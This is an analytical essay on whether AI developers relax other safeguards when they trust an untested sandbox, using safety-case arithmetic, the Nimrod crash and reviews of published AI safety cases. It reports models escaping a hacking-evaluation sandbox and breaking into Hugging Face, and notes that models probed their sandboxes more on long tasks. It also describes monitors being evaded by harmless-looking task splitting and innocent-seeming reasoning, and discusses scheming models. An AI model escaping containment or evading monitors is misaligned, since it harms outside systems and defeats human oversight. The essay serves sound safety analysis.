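# Whether untested containment leads AI developers to relax other safeguards

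## Containment, other safeguards and what it means to relax them

AI containment is the practice of limiting what an AI system can reach or affect while it runs. The companies that build the most capable models train and test them on isolated machines, restrict those machines' internet access, and monitor the models with software. They also cite these measures when arguing that a test, training run or product launch is safe enough to go ahead. The strength of that argument depends on how well the containment works, which developers don't always know. Trust in containment may also lead a company to drop other precautions, never put them in place, or take on work it would otherwise have refused. If the containment then proves weaker than the company thought, there may be little left to stop an accident.

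Suppose a company wants to know how good its newest model is at hacking. A filter normally blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, so a test with the filter on would mostly measure the filter. The engineers switch it off, which they consider acceptable because they believe the model will be working on a machine with no connection to the internet.

A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do. Gold reports in *What went wrong* (CNN, July 2026) that companies often take a model's guardrails off in the test environment and rely on isolation to keep it away from everything else. This isolation can fail. That same month, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped such a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

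### What each safeguard can catch

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching outside systems. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud that run the commands a model proposes, such as a command to edit a document. Each sandbox's settings determine which code can run and which other machines it can reach. The main strength of a sandbox is that it works even if nobody recognises a bad action. If a model deletes every file in a sealed sandbox, files outside it are unaffected.

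Useful sandboxes tend to have openings, which weaken them. A model that writes software needs to install packages, so OpenAI let its sandboxes contact an internal server that supplied them, and that server could reach the internet. A sandbox also doesn't stop people from doing harm with a model's answers. If a model provides working attack code, someone can use it to cause harm even if the model never breaches the sandbox.

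Monitoring means that people or software review a model's actions or reasoning, during a run or afterwards. Some monitors look at network traffic, and others look at the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Monitoring can catch an escape through a hole nobody knew about, because the model's behaviour may still look odd. But an alert does not stop a run by itself. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside its research network two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Monitoring therefore counts as a containment measure only where it can stop a run, though reading a log the following week may still prevent the next accident.

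A classifier is a separate model or filter that detects prohibited activity and can block it. It checks requests to the model or the model's answers, and is the natural defence against a person who wants help with a crime. It can miss requests that are disguised in unfamiliar ways. It can also flag permitted work in a hacking test, because the assignment itself looks like an attack. OpenAI found that its production safeguards would have flagged its model's answers in one such test as unsafe.

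Safety training changes the model itself. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives the example of training a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers also train models to stop and ask when they can't finish a task within the rules. Of the safeguards discussed here, safety training most reduces the chance that the model tries something bad, and it stays with the model wherever it runs. But it can fail in situations unlike those in training, and developers may deliberately weaken it for a capability evaluation. The models in OpenAI's test, for example, had reduced refusals for cyber tasks.

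Human approval requires a person to confirm an action before the system carries it out. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a version of this in which a second model reviews commands that need elevated permissions and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. Approval suits single drastic steps, such as deleting a database, much better than long chains of harmless-looking steps. A person who has to answer hundreds of requests a day will probably start approving them without checking.

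The list also includes clear instructions to the model and the decision not to run the test at all. From here on, "other safeguards" means every precaution except the containment measure the developer is relying on.

Each of these safeguards misses things that another might catch, so developers combine them. This is usually called defence in depth, and it means arranging several safeguards so that harm requires more than one of them to fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers adopting this strategy to limit the damage from any single failure.

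A hypothetical example shows why this matters when containment is untested. Suppose a monitor that can stop the run misses 1 escape in 10, and the company guesses, without testing, that its sandbox lets through 1 escape attempt in 100. By that guess, an attempt succeeds 1 time in 1,000 with the monitor and 1 time in 100 without it, and the company may be willing to accept the higher risk. But if the sandbox actually lets through 1 attempt in 5, an attempt succeeds 1 time in 50 with the monitor and 1 time in 5 without it.

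The multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently, and often they won't. If the monitor gets its logs from the same server that the model has to break into to escape, one break-in defeats both. Engineers call this common-cause failure. It is presumably why OpenAI concluded after the incident that controls must be independent as well as numerous.

### Degrees of "untested"

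Validation is evidence, from tests or from operation, that a safeguard does what its owner claims under the conditions in which people rely on it. The last part of that definition carries most of the weight. "Untested" sounds like a yes-or-no matter, but there are at least four positions a containment measure can be in:

1. Nobody has ever tested it. The developer reasons from the design: the settings rule out internet access, so there is no internet access.
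2. Someone tested it once. It held on that day, in that configuration. OpenAI warns against resting on this, because environments change quickly and gaps open through human error or through several small changes that looked unrelated to security.
3. It has held against weaker models. That is real evidence about those models. It says much less about a new one that can find software flaws its predecessors could not.
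4. It has held under present conditions: the current model or an attacker at least as able, the current configuration, and the same tools, running time and number of copies as in the planned work.

Running time matters because, in OpenAI's evaluation, models were more likely to start probing their sandbox the longer they worked on a task. A sandbox that held through a hundred short runs could therefore still fail in a long one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from earlier technological disasters, argues more generally that safety can only be evaluated in the context of use.

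The word "tested" can cover any of the last three positions. OpenAI wrote that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox its models escaped from, and that the models got out by chaining together previously unknown flaws. There is no reason to doubt this, but readers can't tell from it whether the test involved a model as capable as the ones that escaped, working for as long and alongside as many others. Those facts would show how far OpenAI was entitled to rely on the result.

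Even the fourth position doesn't prove that containment will hold, because a sandbox that has held in every trial can still fail in the next. "Untested" is best read as a measure of how much the conditions of the last good test differ from the conditions of the work.

### Three ways to relax

The most obvious way to relax a safeguard is to remove it, as when engineers switch off a filter for a test. This is a definite change, and there is usually a record of it.

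Not adding a safeguard is harder to spot, because nothing changes. For example, a company might monitor most of its work but never connect the monitors to a new test environment. Whether this counts as relaxing a safeguard depends on what the company would otherwise have done, and the fairest baseline is probably its own practice elsewhere. Before July 2026, OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many of its frontier training runs and in a large majority of its internal use of coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on the hacking evaluations. This was a gap compared with its usual practice, but that alone doesn't show why OpenAI didn't use the monitors there.

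A developer can also take on riskier work without relaxing any safeguard. The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) illustrates this with a rock climber. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher, and a fall from higher up is worse. In the AI version of the argument, a safety measure delays the first serious failure until the system is more powerful and failure does more damage, so it would have been better not to use the measure. The argument relies heavily on the assumption that a fall will happen eventually. If good chalk gets most climbers up and down safely, they are better off using it.

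A more modest claim holds without that assumption: a company that trusts its sandbox might do riskier work in it. It might test a stronger model, let it run for days instead of hours, or have it attack real software. An auditor who counted safeguards before and after would find the same number, and would have to examine the work itself to find the added risk.

### When a trade is justified

Substitution, the use of one safeguard in place of another, can be reasonable. Safeguards take money and time, and a developer that finds a better one shouldn't have to keep a clumsy one forever. But it is hard to tell whether a replacement protects as well as the original or is just more convenient for the developer.

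Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a standard for relaxing safeguards. It expects employers to reduce risks "as low as is reasonably practicable". An employer may reject a further precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. Employers may relax their controls when circumstances change, provided that the new set of controls still meets that standard. HSE does not accept an option that protects people less merely because it is much cheaper. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note to inspectors that HSE has since withdrawn, treated relaxation as exceptional and gave examples of what might warrant it, such as new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought or a large fall in the number of people at risk. Both examples are discoveries about the hazard,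 and neither involves confidence in another control.

Under *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide from the nuclear regulator ONR, an operator who replaces established good practice with an alternative may have to produce evidence that the alternative reduces risk by as much.

Neither regulator was writing about AI models, but the same reasoning applies to them fairly well. A developer can justify replacing one safeguard with another when it has evidence that the new one, under present conditions, covers the failures the old one covered, and when the remaining risk is no higher than it needs to be. For example, a company might have a person approve every command a model runs, purely to prevent damage to outside systems. Dropping the approvals seems justified if the company first moves the model to a machine with no physical network connection and has capable attackers try,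 and fail, to get out. If it drops them because the settings page lists the network as disabled, it has made the same substitution without evidence that the containment works.

The hacking test is harder to judge because the classifier is off to make the test possible, not to save money. HSE's guidance covers a similar situation, which it expects to be rare. When the essence of a business depends on a hazardous design, the regulator can't reject the design, so the question becomes how to reduce its risks. By this reasoning, a developer can justify switching off the classifier but must still explain why other safeguards were missing. For example, a monitor that stops the run when the model leaves its assigned target doesn't interfere with measuring hacking skill.

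Whether a developer was justified in relaxing other safeguards because it had containment depends on what it knew, or could readily have found out, at the time. The outcome doesn't settle this, because well-tested containment can fail through bad luck, and a developer that skips every test can go years without an incident.

### What a causal claim needs

The claim that containment leads developers to relax other safeguards has three parts: that a developer believed the containment would work, that it relaxed its other safeguards or took on riskier work, and that the belief helped cause this change.

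The underlying idea is risk compensation, in which people take less care, or do more of a risky activity, in response to a measure they believe makes the activity safer. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, defines the term so that the protective behaviour must induce the risky one, not just occur alongside it. The study also distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis, the stronger theory that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and adjust their behaviour to stay at it. A developer could relax other safeguards because of a sandbox without having a preferred level of risk.

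How secure developers believe a sandbox to be matters more here than how secure it is, since a leaky sandbox can reassure people as much as a sound one. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review from 2000 in which Hedlund found that risk compensation appears in some settings and not in others, depending on how effective people think the measure is, how visible it is, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. Most of that research concerns people's own health and safety, whereas a leaky sandbox at an AI company mostly endangers others, so the research may be a poor guide to what developers do.

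A developer may record its beliefs about its safeguards in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The stated scope of a safety case includes any assumptions about how well the safeguards work. Settings and logs provide evidence of changes in precautions.

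It is hard to show that untested containment led a developer to relax other safeguards, because missing safeguards have other explanations. In the hacking test, the need to measure the model's full ability explains the missing filter, whatever anyone thought of the sandbox. Competition could also explain a good deal. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told Gold that companies have a strong incentive to go without security controls unless their competitors have them too. Sometimes a team simply never got round to adding a safeguard.

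A missing filter can also be the reason for a sandbox. A company may first decide that the filter has to be removed, then build the sandbox to make up for it. Parts of OpenAI's technical report read this way, explaining that research runs often lack the safeguards that customers' systems have, so the company needs strong isolation to do research safely. Trust in the sandbox may still have mattered, because the company might have called off the test without it. But showing that the sandbox made the test seem acceptable requires different evidence from showing that it was the reason the filter was off.

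The most useful evidence would be a comparison of how one company monitors similar work under isolation it thinks is weak and under isolation it thinks is strong. If it left its monitors off only where it thought the isolation was strong, the most likely reason would be trust in containment. If it left them off in both cases, the reason would probably be cost, haste or habit.

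## How a containment claim supports a safety case

Suppose the company from the earlier example wants to run its newest model on hacking tasks for two weeks with the classifier off. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes a safety case, a reviewer (ideally from outside the company) checks it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator uses it to decide whether the run is safe enough. The system counts as unsafe until the developer gives a convincing argument that it is safe.

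### Building the case

A safety case starts with a top claim about an outcome, because a company can follow its security checklist and still have an accident. The claim also needs a limit, since no test carries zero risk. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a hypothetical model, with a limit of a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For the hacking test, the engineers might claim that the model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into anyone else's systems during the two weeks.

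Nobody can directly check that a model will do no damage during a run, so engineers break that claim into two smaller ones. The first is that the sandbox will hold. The second is that if it doesn't, monitoring will catch the escape and stop the run before the model does any damage. Either claim would be enough if it were certain, but neither is, so the safety case needs both.

The engineers then attach evidence to each claim. The evidence comes from the past or from a practice exercise, while the claim is about the next two weeks, so it takes some assumptions to get from one to the other. Part of the case might look like this:

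| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox will hold | The network settings; a security firm spent a week last spring trying to break out and failed | Nobody has changed the settings since; the model is no better at breaking out than the security firm | An approved internal server can itself reach the internet |
| Monitoring will catch an escape | The monitor caught 19 of 20 practice escapes | Real escapes look like the practice ones; somebody stops the run after an alert | The on-call staff see the alert and let the run continue |

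Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters. A defeater can invalidate a claim even when all the evidence for it is genuine. OpenAI encountered versions of both doubts in 2026, one involving its package server and the other involving the alert about suspicious scanning.

### How an assumption comes to pass for evidence

An assumption about a safeguard does no harm while it stays in the scope of the safety case, which states the conditions under which the argument is valid. For example, "If the sandbox has no route to the internet, this test is safe enough" may well be true. The assumption can cause harm when people who rely on the case later overlook the condition and treat the test as safe regardless.

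An untested assumption can come to be treated as evidence even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose an engineer writes in the scope section that the team assumes the sandbox has no route to the internet. In the main argument, a colleague writes that the model has no internet access and refers the reader to the scope section. A manager then summarises the case for the board, saying that the model will run in a secure, isolated environment. Six months later, another team wants to run a longer test in the same sandbox and cites the approved case as evidence that the sandbox is secure, although nobody has tested it.

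A team may also cite the uneventful first test as evidence. The test is some evidence that the sandbox works if the model tried to get out and failed, but it shows very little if the model never tried. Without good logs, the team won't know which happened.

Monitoring can also go unexamined in this way. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the system description includes an AI assistant that watches for suspected misuse and alerts a member of staff. Their safety argument depends little on this assistant, because they argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In the hacking test, half of the argument would depend on the same line. A reviewer could still overlook it, because a description of the set-up doesn't seem to need proof.

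In his lecture slides *Safety Cases* (2011), Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, taught a stricter rule. Developers need to state the assumptions and implicit judgements in their evidence explicitly, and also argue for them. Developers probably tend to skip the argument. The security firm's report shows that some people failed to break out in a week, but the engineers still have to justify expecting a new model to fail over two weeks.

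### The arithmetic of two layers

All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there is a probability of 0.01 that containment fails during the test, and a probability of 0.05 that monitoring misses an escape. If the two failures are independent, the probability of an escape that nobody stops is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. That is comfortably under the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the test can go ahead.

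Now suppose that 10% of containment failures also disable the monitoring, perhaps because the model gets out through the machine that stores the monitor's logs. In the other 90% of failures the monitor works as before and misses 5% of escapes. The probability becomes

0.01 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.01 × 0.145 = 0.00145

or about 1 in 690, which is over the limit. The sandbox fails no more often than it did in the first calculation. The whole increase comes from common-cause failure.

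A better monitor wouldn't help much. Even one that never missed an escape while it was working would leave the probability at 0.001, because about 70% of the risk now comes from failures that disable both layers at once. Moving the logs to a machine the model can't reach would bring it back down to 0.0005. This is why it helps to look for shared causes before spending money on either layer.

Suppose the company then drops the monitoring because it trusts the sandbox. By the company's own figures, the risk rises to 0.01, which is 20 times the risk first claimed and well over the limit. If the actual probability of containment failure is 0.1, the risk is 0.1, or 200 times the risk first claimed.

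| Situation | Probability of an unstopped escape | Multiple of the first claim |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers, independent | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Both layers, 10% of containment failures disable monitoring | 0.00145 | 2.9 |
| Both layers, independent, but containment fails with probability 0.1 | 0.005 | 10 |
| No monitoring, containment as good as claimed | 0.01 | 20 |
| No monitoring, and containment fails with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 200 |

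Misjudging the sandbox multiplies the risk by 10 and dropping the monitor multiplies it by 20, which together give the factor of 200. A company that overrates its sandbox has a reason to think it can do without the monitor, so the combination in the last row may be more common than it would be if the two mistakes were unrelated.

A real developer would struggle to defend any of these inputs. The 10% is probably the hardest to defend, because failures that defeat both layers are rare, and a company that tests its sandbox and monitor separately won't see them. The calculation is still useful for showing which numbers a developer would need.

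### Nimrod and the fire system that wasn't there

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), commissioned by the British government, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and that a hot-air duct had ignited it.

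The manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* (the review's executive summary), Haddon-Cave wrote that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He thought this assumption fatally undermined the work, which became a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was among them. The ministry's team later rated that hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

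The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes the resulting errors in the Nimrod safety case. The safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system as protection in the part of the aircraft where the fire started, but that part had neither. It also described the duct as in use only while the engines started, but crews used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 operational Nimrods were having about one such leak a fortnight.

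The Authority, which Britain set up after the review, suggests that the imaginary fire system could have discouraged people from thinking further about the fire hazard. This is a guess about psychology, but it is believable, because somebody working through a long list of hazards might see that this one has a suppression system and move on to the next. In terms of the arithmetic above, the safety case took credit for a second layer that would have missed every fire.

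Thirty years of safe flying was much better evidence of safety than most AI developers have for their sandboxes. But part of that record predated changes to the aircraft and how it was used. The permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling dated only from about 1989, and the Air Force had since begun to use the ageing planes much more heavily. Anyone relying on the record had to assume that these changes hadn't made the planes less safe.

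The Nimrod accident only partly supports the worry about containment. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft, so on his account the belief in the Nimrod's safety did contribute to the deaths. But he also blamed budget cuts, constant reorganisation and corner-cutting, any of which could produce a careless safety case even if nobody had assumed the aircraft was safe. The belief also concerned the aircraft as a whole, so this isn't a clear example of one safeguard displacing another. That compartment had never had a fire system, and the safety case made its absence harder to notice.

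### What safety engineers object to in AI safety cases

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained of "paper safety", a culture of producing documents that reassure people without making anything safer. He said people wrote these safety cases to argue that a machine was safe, when they should have examined how it might not be. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) fear that AI developers could make the same mistake.

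Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when AI developers make their safety cases. In established safety engineering, people begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. The literature on frontier AI mostly treats it as a justification that the developer produces around the time of deployment, once the system exists and tests have found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and passing flight tests without a crash is only part of the argument.

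If engineers start the safety case before they build the sandbox, a reviewer who spots the package server can ask for a different design. If they write it the day before the test, they can only cancel the test or explain the problem away. A case written that late tends to become what Kelly called an "apologetic safety case", which the Military Aviation Authority's manual renders as "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". An AI company could similarly argue that the classifier is off, but it's OK because the model is in a sandbox.

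Feakins and colleagues mostly discuss decisions to deploy a model, but developers often have to rely on containment to justify training or testing one. If anything, this strengthens their complaint, since a safety case that begins at deployment comes too late to prevent an accident during an evaluation. OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training as well.

They also object to claims that rest directly on evidence with no argument in between. Their example is a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is followed by evidence, but not by an explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. Writing that explanation would have required someone to state the assumptions. In the hacking test, a security firm's report placed directly under the claim "the sandbox will hold" would look like complete support, and nobody would have to mention that the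 firm's staff spent only a week on it.

Some critics would abandon safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That fairly describes the ideal, but the Nimrod team worked in an industry that already had it and still produced a bad case. Feakins and colleagues give a worked example of their approach but don't test whether it would catch more mistakes. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners consider them effective.

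### What outsiders found in DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) examines the safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case argues that the model isn't capable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Because this argument rests on the model's inability rather than on containment, the review provides no evidence about whether any sandbox works. It does show what outsiders can find in a safety case that a developer wrote about its own system.

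DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, so DeepMind concludes that it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. They had trouble working out what DeepMind was claiming, because the case didn't define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" included its tools and memory. It covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that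 it would lack the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had itself listed several reasons its argument might fail, but said the case would still hold in the near future. It didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

The finding most relevant to containment concerns DeepMind's claim that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to get past human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops nearly all human employees from doing severe harm, and that a model would be under similar oversight. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph supporting this claim, and called it an intuitive analogy. They pointed to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software update sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. This happened without any stealth, because someone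 had access to an important system and the usual controls failed.

The safety case therefore depended on a version of "monitoring will catch it", although it was officially about something else. If oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumed, a model needs less stealth to beat it than the tests require. The reviewers gave several reasons why oversight might be weaker for AI than for employees. Models work faster and can produce more than people can review, and staff who see too many alerts stop paying attention to them. Models also have more "common-mode correlation", the reviewers' term for a tendency to fail together. A thousand copies of one model probably share the same flaws in a way that a thousand employees don't, which is a reason to doubt any calculation that treats the copies' failures as independent.

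Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives. This seems right in general, but their review can't show that either caused the gaps in DeepMind's case, because they had no independently written case to compare it with. They also deliberately set out to show that the system wasn't safe, which is good practice for reviewers but will turn up problems in almost any safety case. They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. They credited DeepMind with being unusually explicit about its reasoning, and attributed the shortcomings to the state of the field.

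### What writing assumptions down can do

A good reply to much of this criticism is that an engineer who trusts the sandbox will trust it with or without a safety case, but writing that assumption down lets other people dispute it. Buhl and colleagues argue that a structured argument helps developers and outsiders find the weak points in a risk assessment, including assumptions left unstated in a company's safety framework (its published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards).

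The DeepMind review supports this. The reviewers could challenge the premise about human oversight because DeepMind had published it. If the company had announced only that its experts considered the model safe, the reviewers would have had much less to examine.

Nimrod is a harder case for the reply because the worst mistakes in its safety case were already in writing. Any mechanic who worked on that part of the aircraft could have told BAE Systems that the part had no fire suppression. But according to Haddon-Cave, the operators and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The Military Aviation Authority notes that the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. Writing an assumption down lets people challenge it, but only if someone who knows better reads it and has a reason to speak up.

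Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and did not want to abolish them. He recommended giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming safety. His earlier speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), described questions such as "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?" as the antidote to assumptions. The new name didn't catch on, and Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

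In the hacking test, whoever runs the package server is the equivalent of the Nimrod mechanic and should see the line about internet access before the board does. The engineers can also state when an assumption expires. Barrett and colleagues want developers to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate a safety case, and the sketch by Buhl and colleagues requires a new case once the model has improved by more than a set margin. A sandbox assumption could likewise expire when the company brings in a stronger model, adds a server or plans a longer run.

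A written safety case can help protect the other safeguards if it estimates how likely containment is to fail. If the engineers put the chance of a sandbox failure at 0.01 and the acceptable limit at 0.001, anyone who proposes dropping the monitoring can see that the test would exceed that limit without it. If they write only that the sandbox is secure, the monitoring looks redundant, and someone who needs to save time or money can cite the document to justify removing it.

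## What the evidence that containment works can show

The engineers in the hacking example put the chance of a sandbox failure at 0.01, and most of their safety case depended on that number. They could defend it by checking the sandbox's settings, paying people to attack it, measuring how often the monitor catches practice escapes, or pointing to the earlier runs in which nothing got out. All four are worth doing, but even together they support a weaker claim than the engineers would probably like.

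### Settings and attacks

A configuration check compares the sandbox's actual settings with the ones in the safety case. It is easy enough to repeat before every run, and it catches simple mistakes, such as a network connection left on. But it only shows how the engineers configured the software. A flaw in the software may keep it from enforcing those settings, and an opening that the engineers approved, such as OpenAI's package server, will pass the check.

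An attack test shows more directly whether a sandbox can contain a model. If the testers get out, the engineers know the sandbox can be escaped, but if they fail, it's hard to tell whether the sandbox is strong or the testers are weak. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, depends heavily on the testers' skill and regularly misses failures before deployment. They were writing about attacks on a model's trained behaviour. Sandbox testers may do better, because people have been breaking into computer systems for longer, but they have to stand in for a new model whose skills nobody fully knows yet.

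A company can make up for a short test by giving the attackers a head start. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect a real adversary to have. For a sandbox, that might mean giving the testers control of the package server at the start and seeing how far they get. The company could also tell the new model to try to escape, which is probably the most relevant attack available. That test is awkward to run because the model might succeed, so the engineers need a second barrier that they have better reason to trust.

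### Practice escapes

The monitor in the hacking example caught 19 of 20 practice escapes, and the engineers concluded that it misses 5%. Twenty is a small number. A monitor that really missed 1 escape in 5 would still catch at least 19 out of 20 about 7% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 22%, and if the engineers put that into their calculation for two independent layers, they get

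0.01 × 0.22 = 0.0022

which is more than twice their limit of 0.001. Nothing about the monitor or the sandbox has changed.

More practice escapes would narrow the range, but they wouldn't become more like real ones, because people stage only the escapes they can think of. The Forum notes that language models used as classifiers are easy to get around when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps, and that a model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while it does something else. A monitor could catch most crude staged escapes and still miss many that use either tactic.

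A detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a monitor that flags every run catches 20 escapes out of 20. Engineers can usually raise the detection rate by lowering the monitor's threshold for flagging a run, but this can give the on-call staff more alerts than they can handle.

Monitoring also depends on someone acting on the alert reliably and in time, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. A drill that counts alerts would have recorded OpenAI's scanning alert as a success, although the run continued. A more accurate drill would count an escape as caught only if someone stopped the run before the model could have done any damage.

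Ziosi and colleagues list maintaining monitors as an open problem, because models and the people who use them keep changing and the signals a monitor relies on may become outdated. They class this as a challenge to traditional risk management rather than a failure to apply agreed methods. Their review doesn't measure how quickly monitors get worse, but it gives the engineers a reason to repeat the drill with each new model instead of assuming last spring's 5% still holds.

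### Three hundred clean runs

The fourth kind of evidence is a record without known escapes. It comes from real work, so it avoids the problem with staged tests, and there is a simple way to work out how strong it is.

Let p be the probability that the sandbox fails in any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bigger p is, the more surprising a clean record would be, so the question is how big p can get before the chance of such a record drops to 5%. That happens when

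(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Drug companies have the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug-safety staff using the rule, under regulatory requirements, to calculate an upper bound on the risk.

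Three hundred clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. At that rate, a company would expect about 100 failures in its next 10,000 runs.

| Clean runs so far | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures expected in 10,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The engineers' figure of 0.01 was for a two-week run. Supporting it with a clean record alone would require 300 such runs, which would take more than 11 years one after another. The limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a 1 in 10 million chance of a catastrophe per year, and under the rule, supporting it would require 30 million clean years. No developer will have a track record that long, so for the worst outcomes most of the support has to come from other evidence.

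The upper bound is the highest failure rate that the clean runs haven't ruled out, so it would be unfair to treat it as the measured rate. After 30 clean runs, the upper bound is about 10% whether the sandbox is perfect or mediocre. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* acknowledges that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. A company with only 300 clean runs hasn't ruled out a 1% failure rate, but a critic who says its sandbox "fails 1% of the time" has misread the arithmetic.

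### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that every run has the same chance of failure, which stops being true when models improve. If 260 of the 300 clean runs used older models, only 40 tested the new one, and the bound for the new model is 3/40, or 7.5%. Before the new model has been run at all, there is no bound. The older runs are still some evidence, because a hole that any model could have found would probably have turned up in them.

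Runs that share a configuration can all fail to reveal the same hole. A company can collect 300 clean runs in an afternoon by starting 300 copies of one model on the same task in identical sandboxes. If the sandbox has a hole that the model needs a day to find, every run will be clean, no matter how many more the company adds. Suppose instead that the company spreads its clean runs over 10 configurations, each of which either leaks or doesn't. It then has 10 independent trials. The exact calculation (3/n is rough for numbers this small) gives an upper bound of about 26% on the share of configurations that leak. More runs in the same 10 configurations wouldn't lower that bound.

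The last problem is that a clean record shows only that nobody noticed a failure. When a study reports that "no serious adverse effects were seen", the medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about burglary. If nearly everyone in a city reports having had no burglaries, burglary there is probably rare, provided the reports are truthful.

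The bound is looser if the company misses some escapes. If it detects a fraction d of them, its clean record limits p × d instead of p, and the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). With 300 clean runs and a monitor that detects half of all escapes, the bound doubles from 1% to 2%. If the monitor detects 1 escape in 10, the bound is 10%, and if it detects none, the record places no limit on p.

The sandbox's record therefore depends on the quality of the monitor, although the safety case counted them as separate layers. This problem is worst for common-cause failures. If a model escapes through the machine that stores the monitor's logs, the escape also leaves a gap in the record, so this type of escape could happen repeatedly while the company still counted 300 clean runs.

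### Reading 1 transcript in 20

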